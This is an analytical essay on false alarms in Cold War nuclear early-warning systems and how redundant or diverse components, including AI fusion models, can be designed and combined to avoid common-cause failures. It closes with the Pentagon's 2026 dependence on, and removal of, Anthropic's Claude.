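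A real rocket can trigger both sensors even when nobody intends an attack. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and the early path of one seemed to point toward the United States. In January 1995 Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from an island off Norway. A second sensor with a view of either launch would have confirmed it. Dual phenomenology helps establish that a missile is in flight, but officers need further tracking and knowledge of the political situation to judge whether it is part of an attack.

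The second sensor is also useful when it detects nothing. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the most important function of the American infrared satellites so far has been to assure leaders that nobody had launched missiles. Hart and Goldwater report that American officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might threaten North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four alarms in those two years led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none led to a missile attack conference with the president. Real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm is false, as the base-rate arithmetic showed.

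Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an alarm takes time. Forden and colleagues write that Soviet radars might give leaders 15 minutes of warning and that satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. But Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the satellites could not give Soviet leaders more time to decide, because the country had no radars stationed far forward. Both claims can be true if the leaders insisted on both sensors, since they would still have had to wait for the radar to confirm the satellites' earlier alarm.

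### Test data in the live computers, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it did not look like a local fault, because the same attack appeared on screens at SAC and the Pentagon. But all three displays showed data from NORAD's computers, so they did not independently confirm the attack.

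NORAD was testing those computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow entered the live warning display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

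The sensors provided the independent evidence. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. They had an interest in saying so, but the satellite data showed no launch, which supports their account. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president on board.

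People stopped this alarm by comparing data from redundant sensors. Better separation between testing and operations could have prevented it. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer but was refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test facility outside the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress.

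### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC officers telephoned NORAD, where staff had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC's display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. After another interval, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

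The fault was in equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's analysis was correct, but its staff had no way to see what their system was sending.

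Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the direct sensor feeds showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues existed only because the error was crude. If the chip had sent every post the same plausible attack data, the officers would have had to rely on the direct feeds and the telephone.

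Ending the alarm set off another military response. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the normal procedure for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no attack.

Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment configuration to find the fault, and the false data appeared again. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says that some SAC crews again started their engines but that officers stopped the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference. NORAD then switched to a standby computer. Investigators blamed the chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown later told President Carter that NORAD could not make it fail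 again.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. According to former defense secretary Robert Gates's memoir, an aide woke national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski at 3 a.m. and reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

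The most important correction was to the instructions for SAC's duty officer, who had been required to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any indication of an attack. Under the new instructions, he first had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version under most conditions. SAC already had this independent evidence, but its rules had not required anyone to look at it before acting. NORAD also changed the format of its line-check messages and gave its staff a display of what they were sending.

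### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite report that the United States had launched a missile. Four more reports followed. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had to decide whether the warning was valid.

Forden and colleagues think the satellite detected sunlight reflected from high clouds over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce background sunlight, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Forden and colleagues reconstructed this explanation from the geometry and assumed the weather over Montana. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

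Petrov judged the alarm false less than five minutes after it began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his Washington Post interview. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the new system had flaws. Petrov also checked for visual confirmation of a launch, according to Podvig.

Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm* also mentions that ground radars showed nothing unusual. This could not have been strong evidence when Petrov decided. If the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that take half an hour to arrive, they would have shown nothing in the first five minutes of a real attack either. The absence of radar detections could only confirm his judgement later. Petrov therefore stopped the alarm at his level using human judgement, before the second kind of sensor could help.

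He relied mainly on an assumption about American strategy, which would have led him to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The Soviet system had a similar weakness. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged it capable of detecting a massive attack but unreliable at detecting individual missiles.

Petrov's decision kept a false alarm from going further in a very tense period, but he may not have been the last barrier to a nuclear war. The system had already alerted the General Staff automatically. A press article held by the National Security Archive says that he chose not to notify his superiors of an attack, while Podvig writes that he reported the alarm to them as false. After a validated alarm, Soviet leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation,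 normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The popular claim that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond the evidence.

The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle. At least one of the two views would always be free of such reflections. The change added diversity within one type of sensor to address a cause of failure that engineers now understood.

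### Can redundancy cause accidents?

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, examined the American false alarms in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan described three ways that adding safeguards can make a system less safe.

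Adding redundant parts makes a system more complex and can create hidden common causes of failure. In 1966 a metal plate fitted as a safety measure in the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking too. Suppose one careful inspector catches 90% of errors. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would catch 99%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, which is less than one careful inspector would catch alone.

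Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. If a new safeguard halves the risk of each operation and the organisation then carries out three times as many, it can expect 50% more accidents.

The June 1980 alarm strongly supports Sagan's argument about complexity. NORAD sent the continuous messages to guard against broken communication lines, but they carried the false warning to the other command posts. The conference meant to end the alarm also led to an aircraft taking off. Such interactions could occur in many places in NORAD's system, which had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions by the GAO's count. In the 1979 alarm, a single cause affected several displays, but that cause was test software, which had not been installed as a backup.

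These events offer little evidence that people left the checking to one another. SAC telephoned NORAD promptly, and Petrov made his own assessment. Hart and Goldwater did find it disturbing that four Air Force commands shared responsibility for managing the warning system, but they saw no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms.

The evidence that redundancy encourages risk-taking is suggestive at best. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that he was disturbed by a "complacency" about handling false alerts. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that American plans to launch while under attack had weakened safeguards such as waiting for confirmation. Neither point shows that leaders accepted more risk because they had redundant sensors. They may have wanted the option of a quick launch because they feared losing their missiles on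 the ground.

High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who put safety first, constant training, overlapping duties and a willingness to learn from small errors. Junior staff can also act on a danger without waiting for permission. On this view, redundancy works if the organisation trains people to use it.

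The false alarms partly fit that account. Officers compared independent sources, doubted what their screens showed and took no irrevocable step. Their organisations then corrected the faults they found. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had, in a real sense, "worked properly" in June 1980, because people corrected the machines' error. The GAO was less reassured and wrote the following year that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

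Sagan could answer that the outcome depended partly on luck, since he argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse. The corrections also dealt mainly with the failure that had just occurred. The changes made after November 1979 did not prevent a different fault seven months later, and in 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

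Warning centres also lack the feedback that helps aircraft carrier crews learn. A carrier's crew practises thousands of landings and sees at once whether each one has succeeded. Officers in a warning centre can become skilled at dismissing false alarms without ever finding out whether they would recognise a real attack. In June 1980, confusion continued even after the controllers had decided that the warning was false, so Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled an attack that began with erroneous data.

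Three events are too few to decide between the theories, especially since all of them ended safely. But they show that adding a safeguard can create a new way for the system to fail, so a designer should include the backup, its test signals and the procedures it triggers in the dependency map.

### One model for both sensors

In 1980 SAC's officers could discover the error because one display did not depend on NORAD's processing. Officers would lose that check if a single AI model merged the satellite and radar data and they saw only its estimate of the probability of an attack. The model would then be a single point of failure, as in the invented warning cell, even if both sensors were working.

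The model may also weaken the rule that both sensors must agree. Suppose that, in a crisis, the odds of an attack are 1 to 100 before any sensor reports one. The model multiplies these odds by 10,000 for a strong infrared signal and divides them by 10 for the lack of a radar track. The odds become 10 to 1, or a 91% probability of attack, even though only one sensor has detected anything. Training could produce such weights if the simulated attacks always had clear infrared signals but often had gaps in the radar data. Giving little weight to a missing track is reasonable while a missile would still be below the radar's horizon, but not after it should have appeared.

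Another danger arises if the software uses one sensor to guide the other. After an infrared detection, it might search the same area of sky with the radar and accept weaker echoes than usual, which would help it find faint missiles. But suppose noise creates a false track in one in 10,000 searches at the normal setting and one in 100 at the more sensitive setting. If the infrared alarm is false, the radar is then 100 times as likely to appear to confirm it.

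These numbers are invented. The loss of independence is an inference from how such software could work and from the failures of 1979 and 1980, not a result measured in a fielded system. The 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* makes the related argument that an AI responsible for integrating all early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the November 1979 alarm for a real attack, because realistic test data would include every sensor reading expected in one. Someone would have had to look beyond those data to recognise the mistake.

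That conclusion depends on where the AI gets its data. If it had received only the contaminated data from NORAD's computers, nothing in its input would have contradicted the attack. If it had also received the satellites' data directly, it could have detected the conflict, but only if its developers had designed it to report disagreements between sources instead of combining them into one estimate. In June 1980, even a perfect fusion model at NORAD would not have helped SAC, because the chip changed the messages after the analysis.

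The article also warns that a national leader who receives only an AI's recommendation would have nothing else to judge it by, much like the commanders who received the finished report in the Chinese ship case.

Agahi sees more potential benefit. She suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. The first idea extends what warning satellites were already doing in 1980, when they still produced many false indications. The second could be valuable, especially if the software also checked messages leaving the warning centre. Neither use requires a network to replace its separate sensor displays with one combined estimate.

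A designer can preserve the protection that SAC had by running a fusion model alongside a display that receives sensor data by another route. That display needs its own processing software, because officers cannot read raw satellite signals. One problem the GAO listed with the warning system in 1985 was that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently. Such differences can confuse officers when the displays disagree about a harmless event. But if every command post used the same software, a fault in it could put the same false attack on all their screens.

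## Choosing different components and combining their outputs

In June 1980, SAC's officers could recognise a false alarm because they had a display with its own route to the sensors. A designer who wants similar protection against an AI system's errors first has to decide whether the function needs AI. If it does, they must choose a second component that differs usefully from the AI system, and then a rule for combining their outputs.

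### Whether to use AI at all

Leaving AI out removes the dependence. Conventional software has no training data for an enemy to corrupt, and no supplier can withdraw a program that the military owns. Engineers can also read the rules in conventional software, which they cannot do with a trained model. According to Mishra and Reiner, specialised AI systems often need retraining when their environment changes, which carries the same risks as any other update.

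The case for AI is strongest when there is too much data for people or fixed rules to handle. No officer can follow 300 sensors at once, and programmers cannot write a rule for every combination of weather, clutter and faint signals. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, suggests that AI could process large volumes of satellite and radar data and so give leaders more time to decide. It also warns that officers may drift from making decisions to watching a machine make them, and that AI gives intruders more ways to attack the network.

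Conventional software can also fail. In 1983, a program apparently failed to filter out the reflected sunlight that caused the Soviet false alarm. Because both conventional software and AI are imperfect, the designer has to compare them for each function.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, offers a way to do this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. He gives six conditions that make a nuclear use of AI less risky, and argues that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. He does not add them into a score, because they measure different things. Applied to three functions, they give quite different answers:

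| Condition | Predicting when parts will fail | Sorting missile tracks from debris | Summarising a warning for a duty officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | Seconds | Seconds |
| A clear truth exists to test against | Yes | For test flights and space launches, but not for attacks | Yes, the sensor readings |
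| The function can continue without AI | Yes | Only if conventional software runs beside it | Yes, with a fixed form |
| Someone can stop the worst outcome | Yes | Only with separate information | Only with separate information |

Maintenance is a good place to use AI. Using it to sort tracks is risky, but may be worthwhile if the officers also have a conventional display. Of the three tasks, the summary is the easiest to do without AI. A fixed form can print "infrared: detected; radar: weak return; confidence: low" faster than a language model can write a sentence, and it cannot omit the word "weak".

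Lin also argues that the risk depends on a state's nuclear forces. A state that might launch vulnerable missiles before they are destroyed needs warning quickly, so every second AI saves is valuable. If it gave up those missiles, an error would be less dangerous and speed would matter less, strengthening the case for leaving AI out.

### Ranking the kinds of difference

If the function does use AI, the second component should differ from the first in the way that removes the most shared causes of failure. The ranking below is for failures that make an output wrong without anyone noticing. It is a judgement based on how such systems work, because the measurements on language models and student programs do not cover warning systems.

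| Rank | What differs | Shared causes this can remove | Shared causes this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensor physics | Natural events, decoys and jamming that affect one kind of sensor | Faults after the feeds meet, and harmless rockets that both sensors detect |
| 2 | Method: learned model or physics-based software | Gaps and planted examples in training data, errors from a base model, inputs designed to fool learned models | False sensor data, or a wrong assumption about how missiles fly |
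| 3 | Training data | Missing types of missile, wrong labels, flaws in one simulator | Weaknesses common to learned models |
| 4 | Base model | Errors and hidden flaws from the original training | Errors that many models learn from the same public text |
| 5 | Supplier | A compromised employee or a bad update | A base model that both suppliers buy from a third company |
| 6 | Computing hardware | A chip flaw, or an intruder in one data centre | Nearly all wrong judgements by the model |
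| 7 | Human team | Individual slips and misread requirements | Mistakes that a hard problem causes in every team |

Different sensor physics comes first partly because it leads to other differences, while a change of supplier does not guarantee any. A model that processes radar echoes cannot be trained on infrared images, so the two models need different data and probably different designs.

Using different methods also removes several causes of shared failure at once. Physics-based software calculates how an object should move and compares the result with the sensor's measurements. For example, once a missile's motor has stopped, the missile falls freely. At an altitude of 300 km, gravity pulls it about 450 metres below a straight line in ten seconds, so the software can reject a crude false track that continues in a straight line, without needing any training examples. But it would accept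 a false track from a good simulator, such as the one that put an attack on NORAD's screens in 1979. It might also reject a real weapon that glides and turns, if the programmers assumed that every missile falls freely.

If the designer is worried about an outage, hardware and supplier move up to near the top of the order, because two models with different training data still stop together if they share a data centre. A difference helps little if the second component is so poor that it fails wherever the first one does.

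### Copies and products with the same base model

Running several copies of one model protects against a server failure but little else. A classifier with fixed parameters gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so all the copies will make the same mistakes and a majority vote will not catch them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so asking one model the same question five times and taking the majority answer removes most occasional errors. If the model misreads a document 10% of the time, the majority will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if something in the document misleads the model 90% of the time, the majority will be wrong 99.1% of the time. An analyst who sees four or five matching answers will then feel more certain of the wrong one.

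Two products on one base model can differ more than this, because their makers may have added different instructions, documents and training. One product can therefore catch a mistake caused by the other's additions. It is much less likely to catch a mistake caused by a gap in what the base model learned or by a flaw someone planted in it. If the company behind the base model withdraws it, both products stop working.

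### Diversity in nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem when computers began to replace the analogue circuits that shut down reactors. When redundant analogue circuits failed together, the cause was usually a slow process such as corrosion, but computers running the same program can all fail at the same moment.

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) describes a way to find this weakness. Engineers divide the system into blocks, such as single computers, whose internal faults cannot spread to other blocks. They then assume that all identical blocks fail at once and produce the most harmful credible output, and check whether the rest of the plant would still prevent an accident. If a block contains software, they have to allow for output unrelated to its input. For a fusion model, this means assuming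 that it reports an attack with certainty while both sensors show nothing.

Preckshot distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. He also ranks the options within each. For signals, the best option is to measure different quantities, such as pressure and neutron flux, through different physical effects. Measuring different quantities through the same effect is weaker, and adding more sensors of the same sort is weakest.

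He warns against several shortcuts that would also tempt the designer of an AI network. Buying from two manufacturers doesn't guarantee diversity, because both may use the same chips or even relabel the same circuit board. A company new to the field may provide diversity but also make basic errors that an experienced one would avoid. Diverse components can still fail together if they depend on each other. Operators count as a backup only if they have enough time and information to act.

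How much diversity is enough remained a matter of judgement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010), written mainly by engineers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sorts existing designs into three families. The most diverse designs use different technologies, as at Sizewell in Britain, where an analogue system backs up a computerised one. The middle family uses different digital technologies. At Olkiluoto in Finland, for example, one system runs programs on ordinary processors and the other uses chips with the logic configured into their circuits. The least diverse designs use different models of processor.

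The engineers also built a scoring tool. It scores each feature by multiplying a weight for the feature's rank within its kind of diversity by a weight for the kind itself. Using different technologies scores 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 points. Buying the same design from different manufacturers scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, a tenth as much. Of the seven kinds of diversity, different manufacturers has the lowest weight and different signals has the second highest, at 0.867.

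These weights are weaker evidence than they look because the engineers did not measure how many failures each kind of diversity had prevented. They counted how often 15 existing designs and national guidelines used each kind, and assumed that frequent use indicated effectiveness. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) tells the agency's reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the tool and that a high score alone cannot justify a design.

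The agency has also become more flexible about when a plant needs diversity. In 2023 its commissioners agreed that an applicant could use risk analysis to justify leaving out a diverse automatic backup. A designer of a warning network could likewise leave out a second system for a function if the dependency map shows that the function is minor.

### Dissimilar computers in aircraft and spacecraft

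Flight-critical aircraft computers must fail less than once in a billion hours. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2010 survey, the two largest aircraft manufacturers pursued this target in different ways.

Airbus used diversity widely in the A320, which entered service in 1988. The aircraft has two sets of flight computers from different suppliers, with Motorola processors in the primary set and Intel processors in the secondary set. The secondary set can fly the aircraft using simpler control rules. In both sets, each control computer is paired with a monitor computer that a separate team programmed in a different language. If the monitor detects a failure, another pair takes over. On the later A340, a pair disconnects itself only if its two outputs differ by more than a fixed amount for long enough, so a brief mismatch does not remove a healthy pair.

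Boeing originally planned to have different teams write the software for the 777 but changed its mind. The 777 has three flight computers, and each contains three different processors. All nine processors run programs compiled from the same source code, though Boeing used a different compiler for each type of processor. The company thought that managing several teams would cause errors. Keeping the teams apart would have stopped engineers from discussing and correcting mistakes in the requirements. Boeing also doubted that separate teams would avoid making the same programming errors, and Knight and Leveson's experiment supports that doubt.

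NASA gave the Space Shuttle a simpler backup program written by another company. Four identical computers ran the main flight software, and a fifth ran the backup, which the crew could switch to by hand. The flight-control part of the backup had only about 6,000 words of instructions, so engineers could test it exhaustively. During a simulation, all four main computers locked up while running an abort sequence because a counter had failed to reset. Running the same software on four computers gave no protection against this fault, but a different program might have.

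The International Space Station had a similar failure in April 2001, a few days after its crew received new software. One of its three main control computers failed independently, and a common cause disabled the other two. Lower-level computers with different functions kept the basic systems running and sent the main ones a command to restart.

### What carries over to learned models

The most useful rule for AI designers is to assume that similar components will fail together unless evidence shows otherwise. American aviation guidance adds that dissimilarity should earn designers credit only for the types of error it has been shown to cover. A contractor who offers a second model should therefore have to name the errors it would catch. Using a different supplier is relevant to supply risk, but it isn't evidence that the second model would catch errors involving unusual flight paths.

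Differences in processor and programming language are less useful for trained models than for conventional software. Preckshot calls a different processor design a very powerful form of diversity because it forces engineers to use different compilers and supporting software. That helps when the faults are in those programs. But a model that mistakes a missile for debris will almost always make the same mistake on another chip, because its learned parameters are the same.

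The nuclear lists also have no entries for training data or base models; the closest equivalent is the specification. Teams that share faulty training examples may train the same fault into different models, just as teams that share a faulty specification may build the same fault into different programs. A designer who used the 2010 scoring tool on AI could give a high score to two classifiers with different processors, languages and developers, even if both were trained on the same launch simulator.

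Comparing outputs is also harder for language models than for flight computers. A flight computer produces numbers, such as the angle of a control surface, so a monitor can measure the difference between two outputs. Two correct intelligence summaries may have almost no sentences in common, and an incorrect summary may differ from a correct one only by the word "not". A useful comparison of language models therefore requires a fixed list of questions, such as "does the manifest name a nuclear component, and on which line?"

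The largest difference is that a reactor can usually shut down safely when there is doubt, while a warning centre has no equivalent safe response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recognises that a common cause can either disable a safety function or trigger it unnecessarily, but an unnecessary shutdown is normally much less harmful than a failure to shut down when needed. In nuclear warning, a false alarm and a missed warning could both be catastrophic, so the designer cannot simply choose the rule that triggers a response most readily.

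### Four ways to combine outputs

Software can combine the outputs by voting, or a simple system can override a complex one. People can also receive separate reports, or a disagreement can trigger an investigation. The table below lists the override twice because its effect depends on its direction.

| Pattern | False alarms | Missed warnings | Delay | Operator trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | Fewer, unless two systems share an error | Fewer, unless two systems share an error | Until two answers match | One result hides dissent and may look too certain |
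| Simple system can block an alarm | Fewer | More | Very little | Officers can learn the rule but may trust it beyond its limits |
| Simple system can force an alert | More | Fewer | Very little | Frequent alerts may teach officers to ignore it |
| Separate reports to people | Depends on the officers | Depends on the officers | Time to read and compare | Officers see conflicts but may count related reports as confirmation |
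| Disagreement triggers investigation | Fewer, if the check finishes in time | Fewer, if the check finishes in time | The longest | Officers learn each system's weaknesses, unless there are too many cases |

Voting works best on simple outputs. For numbers, software can take the middle value, as the Boeing 777 does with its flight commands. If three systems estimate that a missile will arrive in 26, 27 and 400 minutes, the middle value is 27 minutes, while the average, 151 minutes, is useless. The designer must also decide in advance what happens when one of the three systems stops working. Compared with the voting table's figures for a majority of three, requiring both remaining systems to agree would cause more missed warnings, and accepting a warning from either one would cause more false alarms.

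A vote can create false confidence. In the earlier crisis example, two models that shared a tenth of their errors both reported an attack, and the attack had about a 90% chance of being real. Officers who treated the models as independent would calculate 99%, so a false alarm would be ten times as likely as they thought. Showing "two of two systems agree" on a display encourages this mistake. It would help to also list what the systems share, for example "both use converter 1".

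A simple overriding system can catch gross errors by a complex one. Engineers can verify the simple system by proving or exhaustively testing that it follows its specification. Suppose a fusion model has a 1% false alarm rate and a 1% missed warning rate, and a physics-based rule blocks 90% of its false alarms but also 0.5% of its correct alarms. The false alarm rate would fall to 0.1%, and the missed warning rate would rise to about 1.5%. Another rule might reduce missed warnings by sending an officer any track heading for the country's territory, even if the model calls it debris. Each rule is only as good as its specification, and verification cannot establish that the specification covers a new kind of missile.

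Separate reports keep evidence from different sources apart until a person sees it, as SAC's two displays did. They also let officers notice details that a vote discards, such as one system reporting a single missile and another reporting fifty. But officers need time to read both reports, and they may believe whichever display they prefer. To counter this, an officer could record a judgement from the sensor display before seeing the AI's answer. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would show whether officers keep to such a procedure.

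Investigating disagreements takes the most effort. With the same two models, about 18 in every 1,000 harmless events would trigger an alarm from only one model. Another one in 1,000 would trigger a false alarm from both, which the officers would not investigate because the models agreed. An adversary could also cause disagreements deliberately to use up time. The procedure needs a deadline and a rule for what to report if the officers have not found the cause by then.

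### The warning cell redesigned

In the original design of the invented warning cell, which has two minutes to report, any one of five components could cause a false alarm, and any one of seven could cause a missed warning.

The redesign keeps the fusion model but removes the language model and prints the fusion results on a fixed form. It adds a second path that uses physics-based software, which the armed force owns. This path splits off at the sensors, has its own converter, computers and update procedure, and shows the infrared and radar results separately. One officer reads the fusion model's form and another reads the physics-based display, and they report to the warning conference over separate lines. A shared line would repeat the weakness of June 1980, when a faulty chip altered NORAD's outgoing messages.

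The cell can now give three answers. It reports a confirmed missile if the fusion model flags one and the second path shows it on both sensors. It reports no missile if the fusion model flags none and the second path shows nothing on either sensor. It reports any other combination as "unresolved", and the officers say which sources disagree.

Let P stand for any failure in the second path after the sensors, including a mistake by its officer. The other letters keep their meanings: infrared sensor (I), radar (R), converter (C), fusion model (F), update channel (U) and data centre (D). F now also includes a mistake by the officer who reads the model's form. For a false alarm, both paths must be wrong:

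False alarm = (C **or** F **or** U **or** D **or** (I **and** R)) **and** (P **or** (I **and** R))

This simplifies to:

False alarm = (P **and** (C **or** F **or** U **or** D)) **or** (I **and** R)

For a missed warning, the fusion path can also fail because of one sensor, since the model still needs both feeds. The second path misses the missile completely only if P fails or both sensors do:

Missed warning = (P **and** (C **or** F **or** U **or** D **or** I **or** R)) **or** (I **and** R)

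No single component in these equations can now cause either error by itself.

| What fails alone | Original cell | Redesigned cell |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared sensor or radar | Missed warning | Unresolved report |
| Converter, fusion model, update channel or data centre | False alarm, missed warning or no summary | Unresolved report, or one path left |
| Language model | False alarm, missed warning or no summary | Removed |
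| Contract | No summary | Physics-based path left |
| Physics-based path | Not present | Unresolved report, or one path left |

In the earlier example, the sensors and the fusion model each had a 1% rate of false alarms and a 1% rate of missed warnings, and the other components had 0.1% rates. Suppose the second, physics-based path is less accurate, with 2% rates. If failures are independent, combining the paths cuts false alarms from about 1.4% to 0.04% and missed warnings from about 3.4% to 0.08%. If a tenth of the fusion model's failures also defeat the physics-based path, false alarms fall only to 0.13% and missed warnings to 0.17%. The shared cause then accounts for three-quarters of the false alarms, so finding it would help more than adding a third path.

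Despite these gains, about 5% of events now end unresolved. If the conference treated every unresolved report as an attack, false alarms would rise to about 5%, more than three times the original rate. If it treated them all as harmless, it would miss about 5% of attacks, also worse than before. The redesign helps only if the people at the conference can use the separate results to settle most of these cases in time.

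The equations also leave out some single causes that could affect both paths. Test data that entered before the feeds split would appear in both. The developers of the fusion model and the physics-based software may have made the same wrong assumption about how an enemy missile flies. A fire or power cut could disable both officers' displays if the displays are in the same room. The cell would also still confirm a harmless research rocket as a missile.

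The two paths run in parallel, so most of the extra time is spent comparing their results. Suppose the limit is two minutes, the software needs 20 seconds, and each officer needs 30 seconds to read a display. If the results match, the report can leave after 50 seconds. If they don't, the officers have another 40 seconds to look for a cause, and at 90 seconds they report "unresolved" whatever they have found. This leaves 30 seconds for a repeated message or a slow line. A one-minute limit would leave almost no time to investigate.

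The second officer is a larger cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which requires just over four people at 40 hours each, or five or six after allowing for leave and training. The armed force must also maintain a second converter and a second set of software, and test each path before changing it. Sagan's objection also applies here, since the officers may check less carefully if each relies on the other. A cell that cannot staff the extra post could give both displays to one officer, who could still catch a faulty model. However, a single misreading of the two displays could again cause a false alarm or a missed warning.

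## Keeping a replacement ready

The redesigned warning cell would keep working if its AI contract ended, because the armed force owns the physics-based path. An intelligence office that relies on a commercial language model often has no such backup. It has to find another model, get it approved and learn to use it before work returns to normal. The Pentagon went through this in 2026, when it ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model. The removal took about seven months.

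### Four contracts and one usable model

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Seven months later, Anthropic's Claude was still the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. The other three companies had agreed terms for unclassified systems, but the military was not yet using their models for more sensitive work, so it had no fallback where it relied on AI most.

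This is *vendor lock*, dependence on one supplier that makes switching to another slow or expensive. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security approval for classified work. Its model then became part of the Maven Smart System, the data platform that the contractor Palantir operates for the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations with Anthropic, later said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any one model might fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His admission is easier to believe than most official statements about the affair because it reflects badly on his own department.

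GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, with more than a million users, had the same weakness. For nearly nine months after it opened in December 2025, it offered only Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended that plan.

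### The dispute and the removal order

Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", arguing that both exclusions had many grey areas and that it could not negotiate individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The Pentagon also said that a supplier must not insert itself into the chain of command. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that the exclusions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to O'Brien and Toropin's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (2026).

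Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot safely plan around a tool if its supplier may object in the middle of an operation, and a supplier that accepts every lawful use has no say over uses the law does not yet address. Regardless of who was right, either party can end such a contract, so a network designer has to prepare for either one doing so.

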